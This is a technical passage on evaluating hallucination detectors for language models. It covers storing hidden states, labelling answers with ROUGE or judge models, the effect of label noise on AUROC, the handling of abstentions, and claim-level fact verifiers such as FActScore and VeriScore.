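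### Choosing layers and tokens

OpenHalDet can save internal states from every layer, a chosen list of layers or a group of middle layers. It can save them for the whole answer, the first few tokens or the last few. By default, it saves some middle layers at the final tokens. However, the experiments normally average over all tokens of the answer, and several of the detectors read the last layer, so a tester who kept the default could lack the vectors that those detectors need.

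The choice of layer seems to make fairly little difference. Su, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on 5,000 automatically labelled continuations from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and tested them on 5,000 more. Accuracy was 71.2% with the last layer's vector at the last token, 69.9% with that layer averaged over all tokens, and 70.5% with all layers and tokens averaged. With 5,000 test items, differences of about a point can easily be chance. Only the first layer was clearly worse, at 65.3%.

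*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2024) also found usable signals at many layers. Its probes reached 95% of their best performance as early as layer 4. The tasks involved text given in the prompt, though, so errors in recalling facts from training may show up at other layers.

The choice of tokens depends on the detector's purpose. If the test needs one verdict for a whole answer, a few positions may be enough. *Detecting Hallucination in Large Language Models Through Deep Internal Representation Analysis* (2025) reports signals at the first and last steps of generation. Some detectors also use the vector at the end of the prompt, so a program that saves vectors only for answer tokens will miss it.

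A detector that locates errors within an answer needs the model's internal states at every token. MATS, a research training programme, describes one, used on models with up to 70 billion parameters, that flags invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing.

Two teams can both report using "the last token" but have saved vectors from different positions, either the final token's own or the one before it. A model generates each token from the vector at the previous position, and the program normally stops without feeding the final token back in. The final token's own vector therefore doesn't exist unless the tester runs the finished answer through the model again.

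### How much space the states need

Take a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, which are the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. At 2 bytes per number, the hidden states for one token need

32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB.

For 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each, the choice of layers and tokens has a large effect:

| What the tester saves | Per answer | For 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
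| One layer, one token | 8 KB | About 80 MB |
| All 32 layers, one token | 262 KB | About 2.6 GB |
| One layer, all 200 tokens | 1.6 MB | About 16 GB |
| All 32 layers, all 200 tokens | 52 MB | About 520 GB |

The states in the last row take up 6,400 times as much storage as those in the first. The last row covers only the main answers, and saving the same states for five extra answers per question would bring the total to about 3.1 TB.

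Attention weights can take up even more space, because each token has a weight for every token before it. Llama 3.1 8B computes 32 sets of these weights in each layer. The weights for 10,000 answers take up about 820 GB with a 100-token prompt, and about 8.6 TB if the prompt contains a 2,000-token document. A detector based on attention usually needs only a few summary numbers, so it makes sense to compute those during the run and discard the attention weights.

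With an open-weight model, researchers can also save the tokens and a few of the internal states, then recompute any others when a new detector needs them. This uses less disk space but more computing time.

### When the states no longer match the answers

Recomputing states works only if the model receives the same tokens as before. If a tester changes the prompt and generates again, the answers will change and the old labels will no longer apply. The safest approach is to feed the saved answer back into the model instead of generating a new one.

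The generation settings used for HELM are unclear. Su, Wang and colleagues state that they used each model's official default settings, but the documentation that Ecosyste.ms reproduces lists greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable token, with a limit of 128 new tokens. Some models' defaults draw tokens at random, so the two descriptions can lead to different text. If the limit cuts an answer off in the middle of a sentence, the "last token" is the 128th one generated rather than the end of a complete answer.

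A different chat template is harder to notice because the question and answer look the same on screen, but the template's tokens come before the answer and influence every hidden state after them. Converting text back into tokens can also split a word differently from how the model generated it. Saving the token IDs along with the text avoids both problems.

Some current models, including Qwen3, can write a long passage of reasoning before the answer, and a template setting turns this on or off. When it is on, an average over "all generated tokens" will consist mostly of reasoning. The tester has to decide whether the reasoning counts as part of the answer and record where the answer starts.

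Numerical precision is a smaller problem. Most programs run language models with 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits, and different hardware or software may round them differently. If two tokens have almost the same probability, rounding can change which one ranks higher, which may change the rest of the answer. When the tester feeds in the saved tokens, the text is fixed, so the hidden states usually change only a little. A compressed version of the model, with 4 bits per weight for example, has different weights, so its hidden states will differ more.

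Such changes can occur when a tester uses one program to generate answers quickly and another to access the internal states. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that uses vLLM for fast generation and log-probabilities, and the Transformers library for internal states. Recomputing the token probabilities for a few dozen saved answers is a useful check before combining the two. If the recomputed probabilities don't closely match the originals, the hidden states probably differ from those during generation too.

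### What closed models return

None of this is possible with a closed model whose interface returns only text. The main commercial interfaces don't return hidden states or attention weights, and they differ in what probabilities they return. In 2025, OpenAI's chat interface could return the log-probability of each generated token and up to 20 alternatives, but only for some models, while Anthropic's returned only text. Companies change these options, so testers should check what the exact model offers before planning a gray-box test.

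A short list of alternatives is enough for some detectors but not for others. Calculating the probability of a whole answer requires only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, while calculating entropy requires the full distribution. In the earlier example, the probabilities of the three most likely tokens add up to 0.92. If an interface returned only those three, the remaining 0.08 could belong to one other token or be spread over tens of thousands. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the entropy could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.1, measured with natural logarithms. Twenty alternatives will usually narrow this range but don't always remove it.

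OpenHalDet leaves closed models out of its experiments. A tester who includes one can still run verifiers, as well as detectors that compare repeated answers. Since the company may alter or withdraw the model, the tester should generate the repeated answers in the same session as the main one, and record the date and the model's full version name.

### Using another model's states

A smaller open model can also serve as the inspector model described earlier. It reads the closed model's answer while the tester records the inspector's internal states. Some of the evidence for this approach is encouraging. Parchiev and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, read the RAGTruth answers. Probes trained on its hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.88 on question answering, 0.83 on summaries and 0.85 on prose written from structured data.

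These figures probably overstate how well the method finds factual errors. RAGTruth's labels show only whether the source text supports the answer. Qwen3-4B had that text in its input, so it could compare the two, which requires no knowledge of the subject. Pooling answers from different models, as described earlier, may also have helped the probes.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers on models' internal states to find the exact token at which an error begins. They compared the states of the model that wrote the text with those of a second model that read it. The second model's states worked as well or better, even in some cases where the second model was smaller. The models had only 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Errors also start at very few tokens, just 57 of 11,914 in the largest model's test set, so a few more correct detections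 could change the ranking.

An experiment by Su, Wang and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. They trained detectors for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and measured how closely their scores matched the human labels in HELM. The sentence-level correlation was 0.49 when the training data came from the model's own writing, but ranged from 0.24 to 0.38 when it came from the same model reading text by four other models.

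The results are compatible because this experiment changed the model's task between training and testing. The detector learned from states recorded while the model read other models' text, then judged states recorded while the model wrote its own. In the other two studies, the second model read the text in both training and testing. A stand-in can therefore work if its task stays the same, but a probe trained on states from a model's writing should be tested again before it is used on states from reading.

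Token probabilities transfer between models less well than hidden states. Parchiev and colleagues left uncertainty scores out of their RAGTruth comparison because a second model's uncertainty is a poor match for that of the model that generated the text. For example, Qwen3-4B may give the name "Barry De Vorzon" a low probability because it lacks information about the composer, while the model that generated the name may have given it a high probability.

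A probe on a second model's states can help find errors in a closed model's answers, but it can't show whether the closed model's own signals would have revealed them. The probe relies on what the second model has learned, so it is closer to a verifier that is given no evidence.

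## Labelling each answer as correct or wrong

AUROC compares wrong answers with correct ones, so a tester has to label every saved answer before scoring any detector. The dataset supplies a reference answer, and the tester must decide whether the model's answer agrees with it. There are four common ways to do this:

- Human annotators compare the two answers. This is slow and expensive.
- Exact match accepts an answer only if it is the same string as the reference, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation.
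- Word overlap measures how many words the two answers share and accepts scores above a threshold.
- A judge model reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, then gives a verdict.

Exact match works for multiple-choice letters, but it would reject "It was Barry De Vorzon" if the reference is "Barry De Vorzon". Word overlap is meant to be more forgiving. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the number of words in the model's answer gives precision, and dividing by the number in the reference gives recall. The two are then combined into an F1 score:

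F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*The Illusion of Progress* shows how scoring answers by word overlap can fail. The question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". A model replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The only shared word is "1813", so recall is 1 but precision is 1/12. F1 is therefore 2/13, or about 0.15. This is below the common threshold of 0.3, so the correct answer gets the label "wrong".

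If the reference is one word, an answer of n words that contains it has a word-overlap F1 of 2/(n + 1). At a threshold of 0.3, every correct answer of six or more words is therefore marked wrong. Some papers use a threshold of 0.5, which allows at most three words. Word overlap can also accept a wrong answer. If the reference is "24 episodes" and the model says "23 episodes", F1 is 0.5, which passes at either threshold.

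Using recall alone removes the penalty for length, but then a model can pass by listing several names that include the right one. Measures that compare meaning rather than words didn't solve the problem either. *The Illusion of Progress* compared five automatic measures with a judge model's labels. On answers generated without examples in the prompt, ROUGE-L separated correct from wrong answers better than BERTScore and the other three measures.

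### The same detectors under two sets of labels

*The Illusion of Progress* tested how much the labelling method affects detection scores. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open (real Google queries), 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. The researchers labelled the answers once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

The two methods disagreed widely. On NQ-Open, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge. Adding five examples of short answers to the prompt brought the two figures closer, to 20.9% and 35.8%, probably because the model's answers became more like the references.

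To see which labels were better, three people independently assessed each of 200 Mistral answers from NQ-Open. The published figures imply that they found 70 of these answers wrong:

| Labelling method | Answers labelled wrong | Of these, wrong according to people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 167 | 67 | 0.401 | 0.957 |
| Judge model | 91 | 67 | 0.736 | 0.957 |

Each method labelled three wrong answers as correct, but ROUGE also labelled 100 correct answers as wrong, compared with 24 for the judge. The paper describes ROUGE as having high precision in one passage, which contradicts its table and abstract.

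These error rates don't apply to Mistral's answers in general, because the researchers chose the sample to include cases where the two methods conflicted. One method must be wrong in each of those cases, so the sample contains more labelling errors than a random one would.

Switching from ROUGE to the judge changed the detectors' AUROC, even though their scores for the answers stayed the same. These are the results on NQ-Open without examples in the prompt:

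| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the tokens were on average) | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy (how much repeated answers differ in meaning) | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| EigenScore (how much the hidden states of repeated answers differ) | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |

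The paper says perplexity's score on Mistral fell by 45.9%, but that figure divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score of 0.852, the fall is 31%. Perplexity lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. It also went from slightly ahead of semantic entropy to far behind it.

ROUGE labels can also lower a detector's score. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy's score for Llama rose from 0.769 with ROUGE labels to 0.832 with the judge's labels. A reader therefore can't correct an old ROUGE-based result by subtracting a fixed amount.

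In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), Santilli, Goliński and colleagues compared seven labelling methods using four models and four datasets. The ranking of detectors changed with the labelling method. They also collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers. Labels from judge models agreed best with these ratings, while the results for ROUGE depended heavily on the score threshold for counting an answer as correct.

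### How reliable judge models are

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) points out that researchers often use automatic labels without checking that they measure factual correctness. A judge's verdict depends on its instructions as well as on the model. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini the question, any context, a list of "Acceptable Truths" and, if the dataset has one, a list of "Known Traps", meaning typical wrong answers. The judge writes a one-sentence reason and chooses a label by three rules:

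1. An answer that agrees with any acceptable truth is correct.
2. An answer that agrees with a known trap or introduces fabricated facts is a hallucination.
3. An answer in which the model explicitly states that it doesn't know is an abstention.

The same answer can meet both rules. Suppose a model says that Charlotte Brontë published *Pride and Prejudice* in 1813. The answer is correct under the first rule because the date matches the reference, but it is a hallucination under the second because the author is wrong. If the judge labels it correct, a verifier that catches the false author loses points. Li and colleagues describe their labels as a consistent way to compare detectors rather than as verdicts certified by humans.

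In UniFact, Su and colleagues give the judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, the dataset's evidence as well as its reference answers. To check the judge's labels, they first removed refusals, which left 1,602 answers, 890 labelled as hallucinations and 712 as correct. Four undergraduates agreed with 97.42% of the hallucination labels and 99.02% of the others, which works out at 23 and 7 disagreements.

The 97.42% and the judge's precision of 0.736 in *The Illusion of Progress* both measure the share of answers the judge labelled wrong that people also considered wrong. But they don't show that one judge is better, because the tests differed. *The Illusion of Progress* deliberately included disputed answers, while Su and colleagues removed refusals and gave their judge evidence. Su and colleagues also asked the students to verify existing labels, which may have made agreement more likely than labelling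 from scratch would have.

UniFact's judge also comes from the same family as one of its two target models, Qwen2.5-14B. Related models may have learned the same falsehoods, which could lead the judge to accept a wrong answer. The reference answer and evidence make this less likely. Separate agreement figures for the Qwen and Llama answers would show whether it happened.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that a newer judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This figure excludes 147 answers that the judge first labelled wrong and then, on a second look, correct. If human labellers had marked all 147 correct, agreement with the judge's first labels would have been only 88%.

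In all three studies, the judge rejected correct answers more often than it accepted wrong ones. The counts were 24 correct answers rejected and 3 wrong ones accepted in *The Illusion of Progress*, 23 and 7 in UniFact, and 83 and 4 for GPT-5 mini. This may be because a correct answer can differ from the reference in wording or detail. For example, the reference answer to a question about what a topographic map shows is "relief", and a strict judge might reject "elevation".

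Longer answers are harder to label because a judge has to find and check many claims. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) used a language model to label names, dates and other details within long texts. People agreed with 84% of its labels in a sample of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The same system correctly labelled all 729 deliberately inserted errors that it had picked out for checking, so a test on inserted errors alone would have overstated the labels' accuracy.

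### What random label errors do to AUROC

Suppose that half of the answers are wrong and that each label is flipped with probability e, regardless of the detector's score. AUROC compares an answer labelled wrong with one labelled correct. There are three possibilities:

- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − e)². The detector ranks the pair properly with probability A, its true AUROC.
- Both labels are flipped, with probability e². The pair is now the wrong way round, so the detector appears to succeed with probability 1 − A.
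- One label is flipped, with probability 2e(1 − e). Both answers are then really correct or both really wrong, so the apparent success rate is 0.5.

Adding these together gives

observed AUROC = A(1 − e)² + (1 − A)e² + e(1 − e) = A(1 − 2e) + e

and subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5).

With e = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.74. An AUROC of 0.70 becomes 0.66, so the gap between the two detectors shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08. Their order stays the same on average, although a small test may no longer show it.

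Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues give the same formula in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025). It applies only when the two classes are equally common. For other cases, the derivation by Santilli and colleagues leads to

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1)(A − 0.5)

where a is the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b is the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong.

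Even a good judge can distort a detector's score when the target model rarely errs. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge makes mistakes at the rates implied by UniFact's check. The judge would reject about 3.2% of the correct answers, or 30, and catch nearly all of the 50 wrong ones. Around 80 answers would be labelled wrong, including the 30 correct ones. Against these labels, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score only about 0.69. Having people recheck just the 80 answers labelled wrong would correct most of the labelling errors.

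### Errors that favour some detectors

Label errors can raise a detector's AUROC if they depend on something that also affects its scores. Answer length is the clearest example, because ROUGE tends to mark long answers as wrong and many detectors give them higher error scores. A detector that multiplies token probabilities does this automatically, since each extra token makes the product smaller.

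Suppose half of 100 answers are long and half are short, and half of each group is correct. A detector gives all the long answers the same high error score and all the short ones the same low score, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the labelling method marks all 50 long answers as wrong but labels the short ones properly, 75 answers are labelled as wrong (50 long and 25 short) and 25 short ones as correct. When a random answer labelled as wrong is compared with a random one labelled as correct, the first is long and scores higher two-thirds of the time. Otherwise both are short and their scores tie. Ties count half, so the observed AUROC is 2/3 + 1/6, or 0.83.

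*The Illusion of Progress* found this effect in real answers. For Mistral on NQ-Open, answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.934 with ROUGE labels, but only 0.634 with the judge's labels. In another experiment, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times raised an AUROC based on ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no new information.

Judge models are much less sensitive to length, but they can share other weaknesses with detectors. Chen and colleagues measured detectors using several kinds of faulty label, each with 15% errors. Labels made by a language model made detectors that also used a language model look better than they were, while randomly flipped labels made detectors look worse. This matters when comparing verifiers with hallucination detectors, because a verifier that prompts a language model for a verdict works much like the judge and may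 make the same mistakes. A probe trained on the judge's labels can also learn to predict how the judge labels answers instead of whether they contain factual errors.

Researchers can also make their own method look better, even unintentionally, through their choice of labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the labelling method that most favoured each detector. A detector based on the least probable token in the answer ranked among the top three in 12.5% of tests when they averaged over several judges, but in 50% when they picked the most favourable labels.

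To reduce the effect of judges' errors, one paper calculates AUROC separately with each of several judges and averages the results. The standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04 with a single judge, and using four judges roughly halved it, as would be expected if their errors were independent. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the judges make, such as trusting an outdated reference answer.

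### Abstentions

Published tests handle abstentions, such as "I don't know", in three ways. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as wrong, and OpenHalDet excludes them. *CHORD* (2026), which describes a detector that compares several models, groups them with correct answers.

Suppose a model gives 50 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and 20 abstentions. Two detectors both have an AUROC of 0.70 when comparing wrong answers with correct ones. Detector A treats "I don't know" as a warning sign, so it gives abstentions the highest scores. Detector B uses token probabilities and gives abstentions the lowest scores, because the model assigns high probability to the phrase "I don't know".

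| Treatment of abstentions | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Count them as wrong | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Count them as correct | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Counting abstentions as wrong makes detector A look good and detector B look worse than guessing, while counting them as correct makes B look good and A look useless. Neither result measures how well the detectors find factual errors.

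When abstentions are labelled as hallucinations, they can be common enough to make AUROC scores harder to compare across prompts. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when the prompt included examples, compared with 139 without them. With examples, refusals made up about 27% of the answers labelled as hallucinations. The hallucination label therefore covered a different mixture of errors and refusals for each prompt.

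Counting abstentions as wrong can also hide differences between target models. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models' knowledge of people, places and other entities. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave acceptable answers 38.80% of the time. But Llama hallucinated in 30.00% of cases and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama abstained far more often.

Excluding abstentions is the best choice for testing factual error detection, provided the paper reports how many it removed. The judge must still be able to recognise abstentions. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, had to replace a judge that labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. In the new procedure, one model flagged possible failures and GPT-5 sorted them into categories. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations.

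Some cases remain unclear even with an "abstention" label. For one of its example questions, OpenHalDet lists "I have no comment" as an acceptable truth. This reply meets the rule for correct answers and arguably the rule for abstentions. A tester should decide how to label such cases before seeing any detector's scores.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Recent work has tried to correct results for judge error instead of assuming that the labels are right. Most of it concerns the target model's accuracy. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

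true accuracy = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, q₁ is the share of correct answers it accepts, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.7 and the judge accepts 60% of the answers, the corrected accuracy is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%.

The tester has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from human-labelled answers, which adds uncertainty. If people label 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval in this example runs from about 41% to 59%, however many more answers the judge labels. Having people label 200 randomly chosen answers and ignoring the judge would give a narrower interval, about 43% to 57%. Lee and colleagues' condition implies that, when the true accuracy is 50%, a judge must be right on at least 85% of correct answers and at least 85% of wrong ones before the correction beats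 using the human labels directly.

The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, measures how well the judge tells correct answers from wrong ones. It can be low even when the judge's overall accuracy is high. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge that accepts most answers looks accurate when the target model is usually right. For example, if the model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is 90% accurate, but the denominator is zero, so no correction is possible.

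Reusing one target model's correction for another is also unsafe. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. For the judge Mistral Large, the correction's denominator was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate one. A tester who compares target models therefore needs human labels for each model's answers.

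These formulas correct accuracy, not AUROC. If label errors are random, a tester can reverse the earlier calculation by dividing the observed AUROC's distance from 0.5 by a + b − 1. If the errors depend on the detector's scores, this makes the estimate worse. In the example with 50 long and 50 short answers, a is 1 and b is 2/3, so the division would raise the useless detector's AUROC from 0.83 to a perfect 1. A safer check is to have people label a random sample of each target model's answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The tester then calculates every detector's AUROC on that sample twice, once with the human labels and once with the judge's. If the detectors' ranking changes by more than chance would explain, the judge's mistakes are favouring some detectors over others.

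## Detectors that check answers against outside evidence

Once the answers have labels, the tester can run the detectors. Verifiers need a source to search, such as a copy of Wikipedia or the web, but they must not be given the reference answer or the dataset's own evidence, because the labels depend on both. Su and colleagues follow this rule in UniFact by requiring verifiers to retrieve their own passages.

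### One biography in five steps

Suppose a model writes this short biography: "Jane Austen was an English novelist born in Steventon in 1775. She wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and *Jane Eyre*. She died in Bath, and her novels are still a delight to read." A typical verifier checks it in five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. A language model lists the separate statements. This biography has seven, but the last is an opinion that no source could settle, so some verifiers drop it.
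2. Make each claim readable on its own. "She died in Bath" becomes "Jane Austen died in Bath", because a search engine can't tell who "she" is.
3. Retrieve evidence. The program uses each claim as a search query and keeps the best-matching passages.
4. Judge support. A classifier or language model compares the claim with the passages and gives it an error score.
5. Combine the claims' scores into one score for the answer.

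The fourth step might produce these scores:

| Claim | What the evidence shows | Error score |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen was an English novelist | The same | 0.02 |
| Jane Austen was born in Steventon | The same | 0.04 |
| Jane Austen was born in 1775 | The same | 0.02 |
| Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* | The same | 0.01 |
| Jane Austen wrote *Jane Eyre* | Charlotte Brontë wrote it | 0.97 |
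| Jane Austen died in Bath | She died in Winchester | 0.90 |

The average is 0.33 and the highest score is 0.97. If one false claim is enough to label an answer "wrong", the highest score is the more natural choice. With one false claim and 19 true ones, the average would be only about 0.07, while the highest score would still be 0.97.

However, taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely in long answers. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and these mistakes are independent. It will then flag 5% of correct answers that contain one claim, but 64% of correct answers that contain 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰).

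Short answers don't always need splitting, and the verifiers in UniFact judge them whole.

### Judging whether the evidence supports a claim

We call the program that does the fourth step the checker, to distinguish it from the judge model that labelled the answers. One kind of checker is an entailment classifier, a model trained on pairs of texts to decide whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Given a passage saying that Jane Austen died in Winchester and the claim "Jane Austen died in Bath", it might give probabilities of 0.05 for support, 0.90 for contradiction and 0.05 for neither.

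The tester has to turn these three numbers into one error score. Using the probability of contradiction gives 0.90, and using 1 minus the probability of support gives 0.95, so here the choice hardly matters. But if the search finds nothing relevant, the probabilities might be 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The first method then gives 0.05 and the second 0.95.

Entailment classifiers can also miss contradictions that depend on background knowledge. *FACTOID* (Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model wrote that President Barack Obama had ruled out sending troops to Ukraine, but the retrieved document attributed the statement to Joe Biden. A standard classifier may not detect a contradiction, because Obama could have said the same thing without making the passage false.

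The other kind of checker is a language model with a prompt. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gave a model the retrieved passages and one claim, followed by "True or False?", and compared the probabilities of the two words. If "False" has a probability of 0.6 and "True" has 0.2, the error score is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. A closed model that returns only the word gives every rejected claim the same score, so the detector can't rank those claims.

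A prompted model can use its own knowledge as well as the passages, which may lead it to accept plausible errors. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check claims in biographies by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, it accepted 82.1% of them without any passages and 47.6% with passages from Wikipedia. People had found 42.5% of the claims supported.

Checking every claim with a large model is expensive, since a test with 5,000 answers of 20 claims each needs 100,000 checks. *MiniCheck* introduced a 770-million-parameter checker that matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost. Training on realistic but false claims written by GPT-4 taught it to test each fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences. A tester can also keep a copy of a small open checker and rerun it years later.

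Small checkers may need retraining for specialised subjects. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck was right on only 58.6% of claims in a financial test set. Training on synthetic financial claims raised this to 62.6%.

### Precision and F1@K for long answers

FActScore, the measure that Min and colleagues introduced, is the share of an answer's claims that a chosen source supports:

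precision = S / C

where S is the number of supported claims and C is the number of all claims. The Austen biography scores 4/6, or 0.67. A model's FActScore is the average over all its answers, leaving out abstentions.

Min and colleagues had people check model-written biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. The biographies contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the model, and cost about $4 each to check. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies, 58.3% in ChatGPT's and 71.5% in those from the search-based Perplexity AI. Automatic checkers came close to these averages, the best within two points, but a checker can match an average while misjudging individual claims. Random verdicts would give about 50%, only 7.5 points from InstructGPT's score. Testing whether a checker finds errors therefore requires comparing its verdict on each claim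 with the human one.

Precision also rewards saying little. An answer consisting only of "Jane Austen was an English novelist" scores 1. SAFE, a system that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, therefore combines precision with a measure of how much the answer covers:

recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims that an answer needs for full recall, and F1@K is 0 if the answer has no supported claims. If K is 8, the biography's 4 supported claims give it a recall of 4/8 and an F1@K of 0.57. If K is 4, its recall is 1 and its F1@K is 0.80.

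F1@K is useful for comparing language models, but it isn't a good error score. With K at 8, the correct one-sentence answer about Austen scores 0.22, well below the biography with two false claims. The scores of the individual claims are better for testing detectors.

VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims about events or states that a reliable source could confirm or refute, whereas SAFE tries to check everything in a text, including statements such as "3.2 is a number". VeriScore's language model is also given the surrounding sentences, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts claims. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

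For each type of question, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the models' answers, which ranged from 11 to 32. Adding a model whose answers contain more claims can therefore raise K and lower the other models' scores, even though their answers haven't changed.

Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *VeriFastScore* that VeriScore took about 100 seconds to check an average answer of 14 sentences. It needed 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 model calls to check the claims against the results. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to extract and check the claims in one pass, given the answer and the results of one search per sentence. This was 6.6 times faster, and its scores for whole answers had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's.

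Agreement on individual claims was lower. The faster system gave the same verdict as VeriScore on 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different one on 17.6%, and missed 15%. It may therefore be good enough for ranking models but less suitable for showing users where an error is.

Rajendhran and colleagues also print a different formula for recall, min(C / K, 1), which counts unsupported claims as well as supported ones. With K at 8, the Austen biography gets an F1@K of 0.71. If the model had left out the two false claims, precision would rise to 1 but recall would fall to 0.5, lowering F1@K to 0.67, so the version with the errors scores higher. Under the original formula, removing the false claims raises the score from 0.57 to 0.67.

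*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, but runs it with GPT-5 and sets K to the median number of supported claims rather than the median number of all claims. Two papers' scores may not be comparable if they use a different K or recall formula.

### Trivial claims and different ways of splitting

A model can raise its precision by adding statements that are almost certain to be true. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography repeating "Biden is a human" ten times gets a perfect score. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could easily score above 80% without conveying much information.

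F1@K doesn't prevent this. Suppose the Austen biography also said that she was a person, was a woman, lived in England and wrote books. Precision would rise from 4/6 to 8/10. With K at 8, recall would reach 1, and F1@K would rise from 0.57 to 0.89, even though the two original errors would remain.

Jiang and colleagues address this by filtering the claims before checking them. Their program removes a claim if another one already implies it. For example, "Jane Austen was an English novelist" makes "Jane Austen was the author of books" redundant. The program also gives more weight to claims that are hard to guess from generic statements such as "this person exists".

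The way a program splits text into claims also affects the score when nobody is trying to cheat and every verdict is correct. If it treats "English" and "novelist" as two claims, the original biography gets 5/7, or 0.71. If it keeps "born in Steventon in 1775" as one claim, the score is 3/5, or 0.60.

Splitting a sentence into claims can also hide an error. The sentence about Obama and Ukraine contains the claim that the United States will not send troops, which the document supports. But the sentence attributes the claim to the wrong speaker, and a checker may miss this if it checks the claim separately. Song and colleagues describe a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's championship victory "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that the victory strengthened his reputation.

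*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) reports that splitting claims into smaller ones improved verification in some studies and made it worse in others. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers one explanation, that mistakes made during splitting carry over to later steps and the evidence may not match the smaller claims. It makes sense to test a verifier both with and without splitting before choosing.

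### Why the search query matters

A short answer such as "Barry De Vorzon" makes a poor search query without its question. The tester can search with the question alone or with the question and answer together. Su and colleagues compared these options in UniFact using BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query.

In one example, the model was asked who plays Cindy Lou Who in *The Grinch* and correctly named Taylor Momsen, who had the role in the 2000 film. A search using only the question found no relevant passage about Momsen, and the verifier marked the correct answer as a hallucination. When the query also included the answer, the search found a passage naming Momsen in the role, and the verifier accepted the answer.

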